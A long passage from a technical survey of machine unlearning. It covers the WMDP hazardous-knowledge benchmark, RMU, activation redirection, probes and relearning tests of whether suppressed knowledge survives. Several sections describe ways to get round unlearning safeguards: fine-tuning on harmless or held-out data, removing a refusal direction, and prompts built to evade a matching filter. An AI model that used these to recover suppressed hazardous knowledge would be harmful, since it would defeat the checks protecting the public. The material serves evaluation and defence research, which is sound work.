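TOFU uses invented authors, which makes it easy to build a reference model that was never trained on them, but knowledge of invented people isn't a safety concern. The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from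 different organisations checked each one.

Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that comes just before the hazardous step, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. The hope is that a model that loses this knowledge will also lose the more dangerous knowledge.

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The testing software reads the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the answer, without having the model generate any text. Researchers usually also report accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. An unlearning method looks successful if WMDP accuracy falls close to 25% while MMLU accuracy stays the same.

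Low accuracy on WMDP became the usual sign of success partly for practical reasons. The test is public and automatic, whereas developers had kept most of their evaluations of dangerous capabilities private. It also doesn't require comparison with a model that never trained on the material, because 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, is taken as a sign of ignorance. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still ranks its method against an older one by lower WMDP accuracy and higher MMLU accuracy.

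But 25% only roughly approximates the score of a model never trained on the subject, which might beat chance by ruling out implausible options. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it distinguishes that answer from the others. Accuracy near 25% shows only that the letter the model picks has little to do with the correct option, which could be because the knowledge is gone or because something has disrupted the steps between the knowledge and the letter.

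### Pushing activations towards noise

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method alongside the benchmark, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Gradient difference and NPO score the model's output, whereas RMU scores the internal representation at one chosen layer. Its forget loss is

L_forget(θ) = E_F[average over tokens of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖²].

Here M_θ(t) is that representation at token t, also called the layer's activations. The vector u is a random direction, chosen once and then fixed, and c is a number that sets how far along it to go. The double bars measure distance. Minimising this loss drives the activations on hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point, whatever the text says. The retain loss is

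L_retain(θ) = E_R[average over tokens of ‖M_θ(t) − M_0(t)‖²],

where M_0 gives the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. This part holds activations on ordinary text in place. Training minimises L_forget + λ · L_retain.

RMU needs only samples of hazardous text and a retain set, with no questions or answers in either. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They found that adjusting the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, so all the other layers keep their original weights.

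RMU performed far better than earlier methods on three open models. The models' accuracy before and after RMU, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

By comparison, LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, left Zephyr-7B at 59.5% on the biology questions and cut its MMLU accuracy to 44.7%. RMU steeply reduced accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, a side effect not visible in the overall score. These questions test introductory knowledge that Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

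Li and colleagues suggest that steering activations at one layer spoils the final answer because the later layers process the unusually large activations poorly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this steering makes the model less confident about the next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. The paper also reports that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and proposes a version that adapts to the layer. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* attributes most of the effect to noise that overwhelms the model's internal representations on hazardous text, and also describes a smaller, deeper effect.

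Noise could explain RMU's effect even if every hazardous fact were still in the weights. Li and colleagues raised this possibility, noting that because they had changed only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

RMU's success also hasn't carried over easily to other models. Atil and colleagues measured forgetting and general ability with one combined score, where higher is better. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but Llama 3.1 stayed at 0.29, Qwen2.5 stayed at 0.30, and Olmo 3 went from 0.27 to 0.28. Settings may explain some of this, since they found that the best balance between forgetting and retaining differed greatly between models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the layers to update and the strength of the push as separate choices that need tuning.

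### Redirecting activations while the model runs

Gated activation redirection, a method from Turani and colleagues, alters activations without training anything. A small separate program first sorts the forget set into clusters by topic. The researchers then run the model on each cluster and average its activations at one layer, typically about a quarter of the way through the model's layers. Each average serves as a direction that represents the topic.

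When a user sends a question, the same small program measures how closely it resembles each cluster. If it resembles none of them, the model runs normally. If there is a match, the software takes the matching direction and subtracts the part it shares with ordinary text. What remains, rescaled to a typical size, is a vector v. The software then changes the model's activations h to

h′ = (h − α·v) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − α·v‖,

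where α sets the strength. Subtracting α·v turns the activations away from the topic, and the fraction restores their original length, so that the later layers receive numbers of the size they are used to.

On TOFU, redirection scored 0.68 and 0.63 for forgetting in the two tasks, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for a refusal instruction added under the same conditions. Redirection made the true answers less probable, which the instruction largely failed to do. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. It did slightly better than RMU on both WMDP and MMLU.

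This intervention changed none of the model's weights and removed nothing, yet the score fell to within two points of chance and general ability was almost untouched. Such a result therefore cannot by itself be evidence of removal, though it might reflect removal when a method does change weights.

Redirection is the closest of these methods to a nerve block. It acts at one place, only while someone applies it, and leaves everything on either side intact. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the model's parameters, and that anyone who has the weights or deletes the stored directions gets the original model back, so they intend the method for companies that keep their weights private. Even with private weights, redirection depends on a matching step, and any question that step misses goes to the unmodified model. The step recognised 86% of questions about forgotten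 authors, and 74% when the researchers wrapped those questions in prompts designed to get around safeguards.

Mahmood and colleagues try to make this kind of temporary change permanent. They find a direction in the activations associated with a particular person or thing, and attach a small module that cancels activity along it. They then collect the resulting refusals and train the model to prefer them to its original factual answers, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of adjusting all the existing ones. After this training, they can remove the module. They label the outcome "true erasure" when the model rarely produces the subject's name and gives it little probability in the first few tokens of a reply. Both criteria measure only the model's output, which isn't enough evidence to call the result true erasure.

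### Editing the last layers

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, works near the other end of the stack. The problem he addresses is that defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary and much of the same knowledge, so training a model to forget hacking tends to damage its grasp of security. His method first records the model's activations on harmless questions from the same fields as the hazardous ones. It finds the main directions V along which those activations lie, and builds a projection

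P = I − VVᵀ,

which deletes anything along the directions in V and passes everything else. The edited weights are W + ΔW·P, where W is the original matrix and ΔW the change that training produces. For activations that lie wholly within V, P gives zero and the edit has no effect. The harmless activations turned out to be compact. In the layers Ronchetti edited, 8% of the available dimensions captured 95% of their variation on average, which left plenty of room for the edit.

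The main version of the method runs a form of gradient ascent on hacking text, with a cap that prevents the runaway collapse described above. It changes only the matrices that pass on what a layer has gathered from other tokens, and only in the last quarter of the layers.

Ronchetti tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 519 hazardous questions that called for a written reply. Its compliance rate fell from 17.92% before the edit to 1.54% after it, and it still answered all of the matching harmless questions. Yet its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%.

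The written test records whether the model complies or refuses, but doesn't check whether its answer is right. The model can't refuse in the multiple-choice test, because the software only compares its scores for the four answer letters. A model that had become more inclined to refuse but kept its knowledge would produce this split, which is roughly how Ronchetti interprets it.

His comparison of models supports that reading. The training included no refusals, but Qwen3.5-4B already refused most hazardous requests beforehand. He suggests that making technical replies less probable let this existing tendency take over. SmolLM3-3B had complied with 98.8% of the hazardous requests before the edit. It had hardly any tendency to refuse, and after the edit it still complied with hazardous requests almost as readily as with harmless ones.

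The split between the two tests doesn't show that the edited Qwen model could still write a working attack. The tests use different questions, and picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unaided. But Ronchetti points out that someone who had narrowed a problem down to a few possibilities could still use the model to choose between them.

In a third model, Granite-4.2-3B, the same method did lower WMDP accuracy from 38.40% to 28.13%, close to chance, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 52.37% to 32.31%. This looks much more like general damage than selective loss of hacking knowledge.

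### Which methods could remove information

Ren and colleagues point out that removing knowledge from a model requires changing its weights. Filters, prompt instructions and gated redirection leave the weights unchanged, so they can only suppress knowledge. Refusal training does change the weights, but it teaches the model a new reply and does not directly target the old knowledge, so any removal would be a side effect.

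Gradient difference and NPO are more plausible as removal methods. They train directly against the forget set's text and can adjust any weight in the model, so they could in principle erase the information. Ren and colleagues class them as methods intended for removal. But both losses score only the output, so a model can satisfy them by withholding the information without losing it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make the general point that a change in the weights doesn't by itself establish that unlearning has succeeded.

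RMU and orthogonal boundary unlearning are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues group RMU with the suppression methods even though it changes weights. Both methods could remove whatever is stored in the layers they edit, but not facts stored elsewhere. Orthogonal boundary unlearning leaves the first three quarters of the layers unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge stored there is still present when the edited layers run.

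## Reading what remains in the internal representations

Someone who has a model's weights can look for surviving knowledge by running material from the forget set through the model and examining its internal representations. Much of this research uses image classifiers, because training a small classifier without the forget set, to serve as a reference, takes little compute.

### Why matching outputs prove little

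Imagine an image classifier that has unlearned airplanes. It reduces each picture to two numbers, a and b, and its output layer then computes a score

s = 1·a + 0·b.

If s is positive the model answers "bird", and otherwise it answers "ship". The number b is 1 for every airplane picture and 0 for every other picture. One airplane photo gives (s, b) = (0.7, 1), so the model calls it a bird. A model retrained without airplanes might give (0.7, 0) for the same photo and also call it a bird. The outputs are identical, but anyone who looks at b in the first model can pick out every airplane.

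Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove a general version of this. Let h(x) be the retrained model's representation of picture x, and let W be the matrix of weights in the output layer. Choose a vector z, other than zero, for which Wz = 0. In the example, z is (0, 1). Now suppose the unlearned model's representation is h(x) + z for pictures in the forget set and h(x) for all others. On the forget set, its output is

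W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x),

which is exactly the retrained model's output, although z still marks every forgotten picture.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. A suitable z always exists when the representation has more numbers than the output layer has outputs, as in a classifier that describes a picture with hundreds of numbers and chooses among ten classes. Language models usually have far more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in the representation, so there may be no direction in which the final representation can change without affecting the output. But a later layer can still cancel information from an intermediate one. Most tests also use only the model's answer, which reveals much less than the full list of probabilities.

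Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how little a classifier has to change to pass an output test. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. When the fine-tuning could change every weight, the model still recognised 47.67% of pictures from the tenth class. When it could change only the output layer, accuracy on the tenth class fell to zero, while accuracy on the other nine dropped from 93.98% to 93.20%. Although this second model appeared to have forgotten the tenth class completely, its internal representations were exactly the same as the original's.

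Gao and colleagues also explain this through the output layer, which has one weight vector for each class. A class scores highly when its vector points in the same direction as the picture's representation. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the vector for airplanes lines up with μ, the average representation of airplane pictures. Gao and colleagues prove that if the representations stay fixed, the best solution for a form of gradient ascent is to replace that vector with −(1 − γ)μ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The new vector points away from μ, so the model never predicts that class, but the representations of airplane pictures still form their own cluster.

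### Training a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from a model's internal representations. The researcher freezes the model, records the representation h for many examples, and fits weights w and a constant c so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

is close to 1 for examples with the property of interest and close to 0 for the rest. The probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If it does well on examples it hasn't trained on, the information is probably there in an easily readable form.

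Gao and colleagues made a classifier unlearn one CIFAR-10 class by training it on random labels for that class. Its accuracy on the class fell to zero, but a probe on its last-layer representations still recognised 92.49% of the pictures, compared with 94.02% for the original model. Earlier work on language models had found similar results. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that when a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books answered wrongly, probes could often still find the right answer inside it. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on random labels had little effect on what probes could read from the model's representations.

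These scores don't prove that the knowledge survived, because the same probe can also score high on a model that never had it. Gao and colleagues retrained a classifier without the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, and a probe still recognised 77.35% of that class's pictures from the retrained model's representations. On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85.20% with the retrained model, compared with 75.00% with the original.

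Gao and colleagues trained each probe on labelled pictures from every class, including the forgotten one, so a probe could learn to detect that class even in a retrained model that was never trained on it. For example, a network trained to tell birds from ships already represents wings and sky, and a probe can combine these to detect airplanes. The score of 92.49% should therefore be compared with the retrained model's 77.35%, and the gap of about 15 points is evidence that some knowledge survived. On CIFAR-100, the probe score after random-label unlearning was 79.00%, lower than the retrained model's, so this test gives no evidence of surviving knowledge there.

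Training a probe on different items from the ones it will be tested on prevents it from learning the test answers during training. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited language models to give the wrong sport for certain athletes, then examined them with probes trained on other athletes. After some kinds of edit, the probes found the original sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Schone and colleagues' study of arm amputees had a similar safeguard, since their classifier learned finger movements from scans made before surgery.

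### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

Yong and colleagues compared the whole pattern of representations, not just the readability of one label, with what retraining would have produced. Their main experiment used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with airplanes as the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. They applied seven unlearning methods and trained ten reference models without airplanes, which differed only in their random seeds. They held out another retrained model to check that the test would pass a model that had never seen the class.

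They could not compare the representations number by number, because two networks trained separately may use different numbers for the same feature. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between pictures instead. Each model processes the same n pictures, and its representations go into a table, X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per picture. After subtracting the average row from each table, the researcher computes XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is an n-by-n grid showing how similarly a model represents every pair of pictures. The score is

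CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two grids and adding up the results, and the double bars give the overall size of a grid. A score of 1 means the two models arrange the pictures in the same way, apart from rotation and scale, while a score near 0 means their arrangements have almost nothing in common.

The table gives CKA on airplane pictures, averaged over the retrained reference models, along with the output and probe accuracies in per cent.

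| Model | Output accuracy, airplanes | Output accuracy, other classes | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | Probe accuracy, airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.35 | 0.580 | 98.20 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.00 | 98.74 | 0.800 | 45.14 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 98.98 | 0.517 | 46.02 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 97.39 | 0.603 | 70.24 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 97.87 | 0.087 | 74.68 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 98.36 | 0.627 | 83.38 |
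| POUR-D | 0.02 | 96.90 | 0.630 | 70.24 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 84.27 | 0.443 | 49.38 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 27.55 | 0.017 | 54.18 |

SCRUB trains a model to diverge from its original version on the forget set and match it elsewhere. The resulting model's outputs look perfect. It never answers "airplane", and it classifies everything else as well as a retrained model does. But its similarity to the retrained models is only 0.517, compared with 0.800 for a held-out retrained model. Random variation in training doesn't explain the difference, because pairs of retrained models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored below that range.

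Yong and colleagues conclude that output tests overestimate how well unlearning works. That is right if success means matching a retrained model, but low similarity doesn't show that knowledge of airplanes survives. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, had a similarity score of 0.580, higher than SCRUB's. The probe also recovered hardly more information about airplanes from the SCRUB model than from the retrained one. Among the unlearning methods, POUR-P had one of the highest similarity scores and the highest probe score. CKA therefore detects that unlearning has left a model in an unusual state, which may result from surviving knowledge, damage or both.

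A further measurement suggests that damage is part of the explanation. Yong and colleagues calculated how the average representation shifted during unlearning and compared this with the shift that retraining would have caused. The cosine between the two shifts is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. On airplanes, SCRUB scored 0.925, close to the held-out model's 0.956. But SCRUB also moved the representations of the other nine classes, which it was supposed to leave alone, and it moved them in the wrong direction, scoring −0.280 compared with the held-out model's 0.543.

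SCRUB's good probe result may not carry over to larger models either. When Yong and colleagues applied SCRUB to a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, the model still recognised 67.77% of the images in the class it should have forgotten.

The probe scores are also hard to compare between studies. The retrained model scored 45.14% here and 77.35% in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though both experiments used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The forgotten class, the training and the probe's settings could all contribute, so a probe score is hard to interpret without the score of a retrained model from the same experiment.

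### Measuring what unlearning took away

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the researcher must decide what the probe should look for. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained probes to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. They tested language models with seven to nine billion weights on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter material. The probes could still recognise forgotten texts after every major unlearning method the researchers tried.

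They then asked how much of this information the original model had already contained, and how much unlearning had taken away. Let Y be 1 for a text in the forget set and 0 for any other text. Let B be the text's representation in the model before unlearning, and U its representation afterwards. The mutual information I(Y; B) measures, in bits, how much B reveals about Y. If half the texts come from the forget set, a representation that always identifies them provides one bit, and a useless one provides zero. Goel and colleagues divide the information as follows:

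I(Y; B) = unlearned + residual

I(Y; U) = new + residual

I(Y; B, U) = unlearned + new + residual + synergy

The unlearned part is present only before unlearning, and the new part only afterwards. The residual part is in both models. Synergy can be learned only by looking at both representations together.

There are four unknowns and three equations, so one quantity needs its own definition. Goel and colleagues define the residual part by training two probes, f₁ on B and f₂ on U, that must both predict Y and agree with each other. If L is the lowest average prediction error, measured in bits, that the pair can reach, then

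residual = H(Y) − L,

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at a representation. Suppose unlearning has erased every sign of membership from U. Then f₂ can only guess, and f₁ has to match its guesses even though B contains the answer. L rises to H(Y), and the residual is zero.

In a Llama model tested on TOFU, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual information, gradient difference 0.32, NPO 0.26 and RMU 0.08. A model retrained without the forgotten authors had 0.002 bits. Goel and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, so a high figure is a warning sign, but information may remain even when the figure is low.

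The exact figures are also less trustworthy than the ranking of the methods. All these methods start from the same model, so the unlearned and residual parts should add up to the same I(Y; B) for each method. Instead, they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU, so either the estimates contain large errors or they do not share a baseline.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether residual information predicts how easily an attacker can undo the unlearning, using two known attacks. One briefly fine-tunes the model on harmless examples, and the other removes a direction in the activations associated with refusal. Across the models and methods they tested, residual information correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, and with the success of removing the direction at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard membership test based on output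 probabilities had weaker correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for removing the direction. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, residual information accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in the attacks' success. High residual information is therefore a useful warning, but a model with little of it could still be vulnerable.

Even an accurate membership probe recovers very little content. It may show that a model recognises an invented author's name without revealing the author's birthplace or the titles of any books. A privacy regulator might object to the recognition alone, but someone worried about bioweapons needs to know whether the model can still produce the dangerous details.

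The two groups of text may also differ in ways that any competent model would detect. TOFU mostly avoids this problem because all its authors are invented in the same way, and the near-zero result for the retrained model suggests that little else distinguished the groups. The problem would be much harder to avoid with the biology papers and Wikipedia text that Li and colleagues used for RMU. A model that had never seen those papers could still distinguish them from the Wikipedia text by subject and style, and a membership probe would then score highly without detecting any memory of the papers.

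### Information that a model cannot use

Even when a probe finds the forgotten answer itself, the model may be unable to use it. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) followed small language models as they learned tasks such as copying, sorting and arithmetic. Probes could read the correct output from the representations before the models could produce it. Shortly before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got none of the answers right, while a probe identified 81% of the individual digits.

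The two scores are not directly comparable, because an answer counted as right only if all five digits were correct. But if errors at each digit were independent, 81% accuracy per digit would make about 35% of whole answers correct, so the probe was detecting information that the model wasn't using. Billa studied models that were acquiring capabilities, not losing them. Still, an unlearned model could be in a similar state, with the answer in its representations but no working connection from there to the output.

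A probe may also learn for itself some of what it seems to find in the model. On a task of comparing two numbers, probes scored highly even when the model's weights were still random. Billa attributes this to the probe learning the relationship between the structured inputs and a handful of possible answers. A probe on a model with random weights is therefore a useful control, alongside one on a retrained model.

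Researchers can test whether a model relies on a piece of information by changing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Protected QL-Memory*, Nti (2025) did this with a document classifier that had a separate memory component. Swapping the stored memories between examples cut accuracy on a test of the memory by more than 86 percentage points, which shows that the memories held specific, readable information. But the same swap changed the classifier's score for sorting real news stories and reviews by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it barely relied on that information for this task.

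How much the remaining information matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If a representation encodes a patient's diagnosis, an attacker with the weights can read the diagnosis with a probe, whether or not the model uses it. But helping someone grow a virus takes much more than a single readable fact.

### Knowledge that a probe misses

Probes can also miss knowledge that survives. The knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the representation if the input doesn't activate it, or if something overwrites the result before the probe reads it.

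Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. He invented 156 people and assigned each one of 12 birth cities. The models learned the cities of 108 of these people, then had to forget the cities of 48 of them. Kaleem also built a model that had never learned those 48 people's cities, and several in which he knew the information had survived. For the latter, he applied NPO but froze the lower layers, so the cities remained readable there no matter how well the upper layers hid them.

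Probes can detect at least one kind of suppression that questions miss. Answers from the suppressed and never-taught models were nearly indistinguishable, with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 means that two groups are indistinguishable and 1 means that every score in one exceeds every score in the other. Probes on the last layer separated the models at 0.81 to 0.89. Each probe was trained only on other people, so it had not learned the tested person's city from a label.

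The result changed when Kaleem applied NPO and RMU to Qwen3 without freezing the lower layers. Probes identified the forgotten cities with 11 to 17% accuracy after NPO and 10% after RMU. The never-taught model also scored 10%, and guessing would give about 8%. By this test, RMU had removed the cities completely and NPO had come close. Yet both models relearned the cities faster than the never-taught model. Similarly, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on unrelated web text restored the biology performance that larger models had lost to unlearning.

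RMU's design may explain why the probes found so little. Kaleem's version scrambled the representations at the last token of the question, from the 21st of 28 layers onwards. His probes read the same token at the 21st and last layers, so they were reading representations that RMU had been trained to scramble. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a similar effect in larger models, where RMU may overwrite the representation once it detects a harmful prompt.

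This also casts doubt on RMU's low residual score in Goel and colleagues' study. They estimated residual information from the final layer, after RMU's disruption had passed through the rest of the model. The score of 0.08 bits could mean that RMU removed most of the information or that it made the information unreadable at that layer.

The logit lens found some of the information that Kaleem's probes had missed in the same representations. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens are already probable at that point. In the middle layers of the RMU model, the correct city was still more probable than in the never-taught model, with an AUROC of 0.76. After NPO, the correct city was less probable than in the never-taught model, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.42. This is also suspicious, because a model that had never learned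 a person's birth city would not be expected to give the correct one in particular a lower probability.

Kaleem's models also show why the distance that representations move is a poor measure of removal. An earlier version of his study counted a change as specific to the forget set if the forget set's representations moved at least 1.5 times as far as those of people the model had never learned about. He tried this rule on LEACE, a mathematical procedure that erases all linearly readable information about a concept. After LEACE, probes could no longer find any of the cities, but in GPT-2 the change failed the rule at every layer. In Qwen3, one model passed the rule even though its first 27 layers still held the cities intact.

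Kaleem tested small models on simple, single-word facts, and NPO reached his target for forgetting on Qwen3 only after he relaxed his limit on general damage. Larger models may store facts differently. But even one case in which a probe finds nothing and the knowledge comes back easily shows that a failed probe cannot prove removal.

Looking for traces in the weights would avoid having to find an input that activates them. Kaleem credits Hong and colleagues (2024) with measuring such traces for unlearned concepts, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. The 2026 studies have instead mostly compared representations with those of retrained models and checked the measurements on models whose contents are known. Goel and colleagues leave extending their method to weights for future work. Kaleem suggests that unlearned models may relearn quickly because their weights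 are still close to the values that encoded the facts, even when a linear probe can no longer recover those facts from the representations.

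## Bringing back a suppressed capability

A failed probe can't prove that knowledge is gone, so researchers also test unlearned models by trying to bring the lost capability back. The simplest relearning test trains the model on the forget set again and records how quickly its accuracy recovers. A fast recovery is not conclusive evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because the forget set contains the answers and the model may just be learning them anew.

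A model can also do well on such a test without any hidden knowledge. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) tried to delete individual photos from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One original model recognised 100% of those photos. A model retrained without them recognised 92.06% before any relearning, presumably because it had trained on many similar photos with the same labels. A relearning test on these photos would start from 92%, so a final score in the mid-nineties would not be evidence that knowledge had survived. When a whole class was deleted, the retrained model recognised none of it. Even then, the features it had learned from other classes would probably help it learn the missing class faster than a new network would. The paper's relearning measure therefore compares the unlearned model with a retrained model given the same training.

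That control is rarely affordable for a large language model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) reduced the need for it by training the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. Later studies of re-elicitation have taken up the question in the paper's title.

### Removal as a property of the weights

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and a developer had trained a model in that world. Its weights would differ slightly from those of the model we have. If a developer in each world then removes the founding date completely, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model came from. The two models may still differ because training involves chance, but any difference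 should be unrelated to the date.

In symbols, let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the quantity that Goel and colleagues estimated for internal representations. Applying it to the weights makes the standard much stricter. If the weights contain no information about the answer, no probe, question or further training can extract any, and an attacker who gets the answer right has either guessed or learned it elsewhere.

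The definition only makes sense for answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough idea of modern history can rule out most founding dates for the World Health Organization, but not 1949. A developer also can't check the definition directly, because they have only one model from one world. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate the remaining information by attacking the model.

The testers begin with a set of facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. The developer makes the model unlearn the whole set. The testers then split the set at random into two parts, T and V, and give the attacker the unlearned weights and the facts in T. The attacker tries to answer questions about V. Since T contains no information about V, any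 success beyond guessing must come from information in the weights.

A developer who wants real removal should look for the procedure U that makes

max over attacks of E[accuracy on V of Attack_T(U(θ))]

as small as possible, where E is an average over different ways of splitting the facts. Nobody can try every attack, so Deeb and Roger use one, which is to train the unlearned model on T. If unlearning has taught the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, training on T should weaken the tendency, and V should come back too. If the facts have gone, there is nothing in the weights for the training to bring back.

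### Most of the knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. Three of their datasets contained knowledge the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. To make these facts independent, they grouped MMLU's subjects into ten categories with little overlap. Many WMDP questions rely on the same piece of information, so they applied a strict filter that kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

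They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one wording. They compared gradient difference, RMU (which disrupts internal representations) and a third method that trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option in a question. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

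Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on false statements lowered it less. Deeb and Roger then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

The recovery rate for knowledge from the original training was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

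We should correct the recovery rate for chance, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose the original model scores 80% on V. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 70%, while guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. If we subtract 25 points for guessing from both scores, the unlearned model has kept about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

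The need to protect the model's other abilities does not seem to explain why the methods failed. Deeb and Roger checked this on the historical dates by increasing the strength of RMU. Even when accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, the model still recovered much of its accuracy on the forgotten dates after training on T. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU.

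### Facts added by fine-tuning

Historical dates could still be linked in ways Deeb and Roger had missed, so their fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years. No model's original training data could have included these people, and one person's birth year gives no information about another's. The researchers had to teach the model the birth years by fine-tuning before they could test unlearning on them.

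With this dataset, they could also run a control on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. They trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so training on T teaches a model very little about V, as the design requires. If an unlearned model scored much higher after the same training, the difference would have to come from information that survived in its weights.

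After RMU, the recovery rate for the birthdays was high again. After gradient difference and training on false statements, it was below 35%, which is close to what complete removal would produce. If the original model scores nearly 100%, a model that never learned the birthdays and scores 31.2% would have a recovery rate of just over 31%. A rate just below 35% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the knowledge survived.

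Two methods that failed on knowledge from the original training appear to have worked on facts added later. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. But they tested only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on how it was built. An earlier version accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and the attack recovered the information. After the researchers corrected the data in response to a reviewer's question, the attack failed to recover most of the information.

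The difference matters for benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning. A method that passes a test on invented authors may fail on the knowledge that developers want to remove. But the fast relearning of Kaleem's invented birth cities suggests that recently added facts can leave traces too.

### Hiding facts in a known place

In all these experiments, the researchers inferred from the recovery that the facts had survived. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew beforehand that the facts would survive. They froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half on the invented birthdays until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. The weights that had learned the birthdays could not change during unlearning, so the information stayed in the model regardless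 of how it answered afterward.

They also made the suppression selective. The retain set consisted of other birthdays of the same kind, so the model had to withhold some people's birth years and keep giving other people's, rather than refuse to give birthdays in general. Many attempts failed, and the best version scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones.

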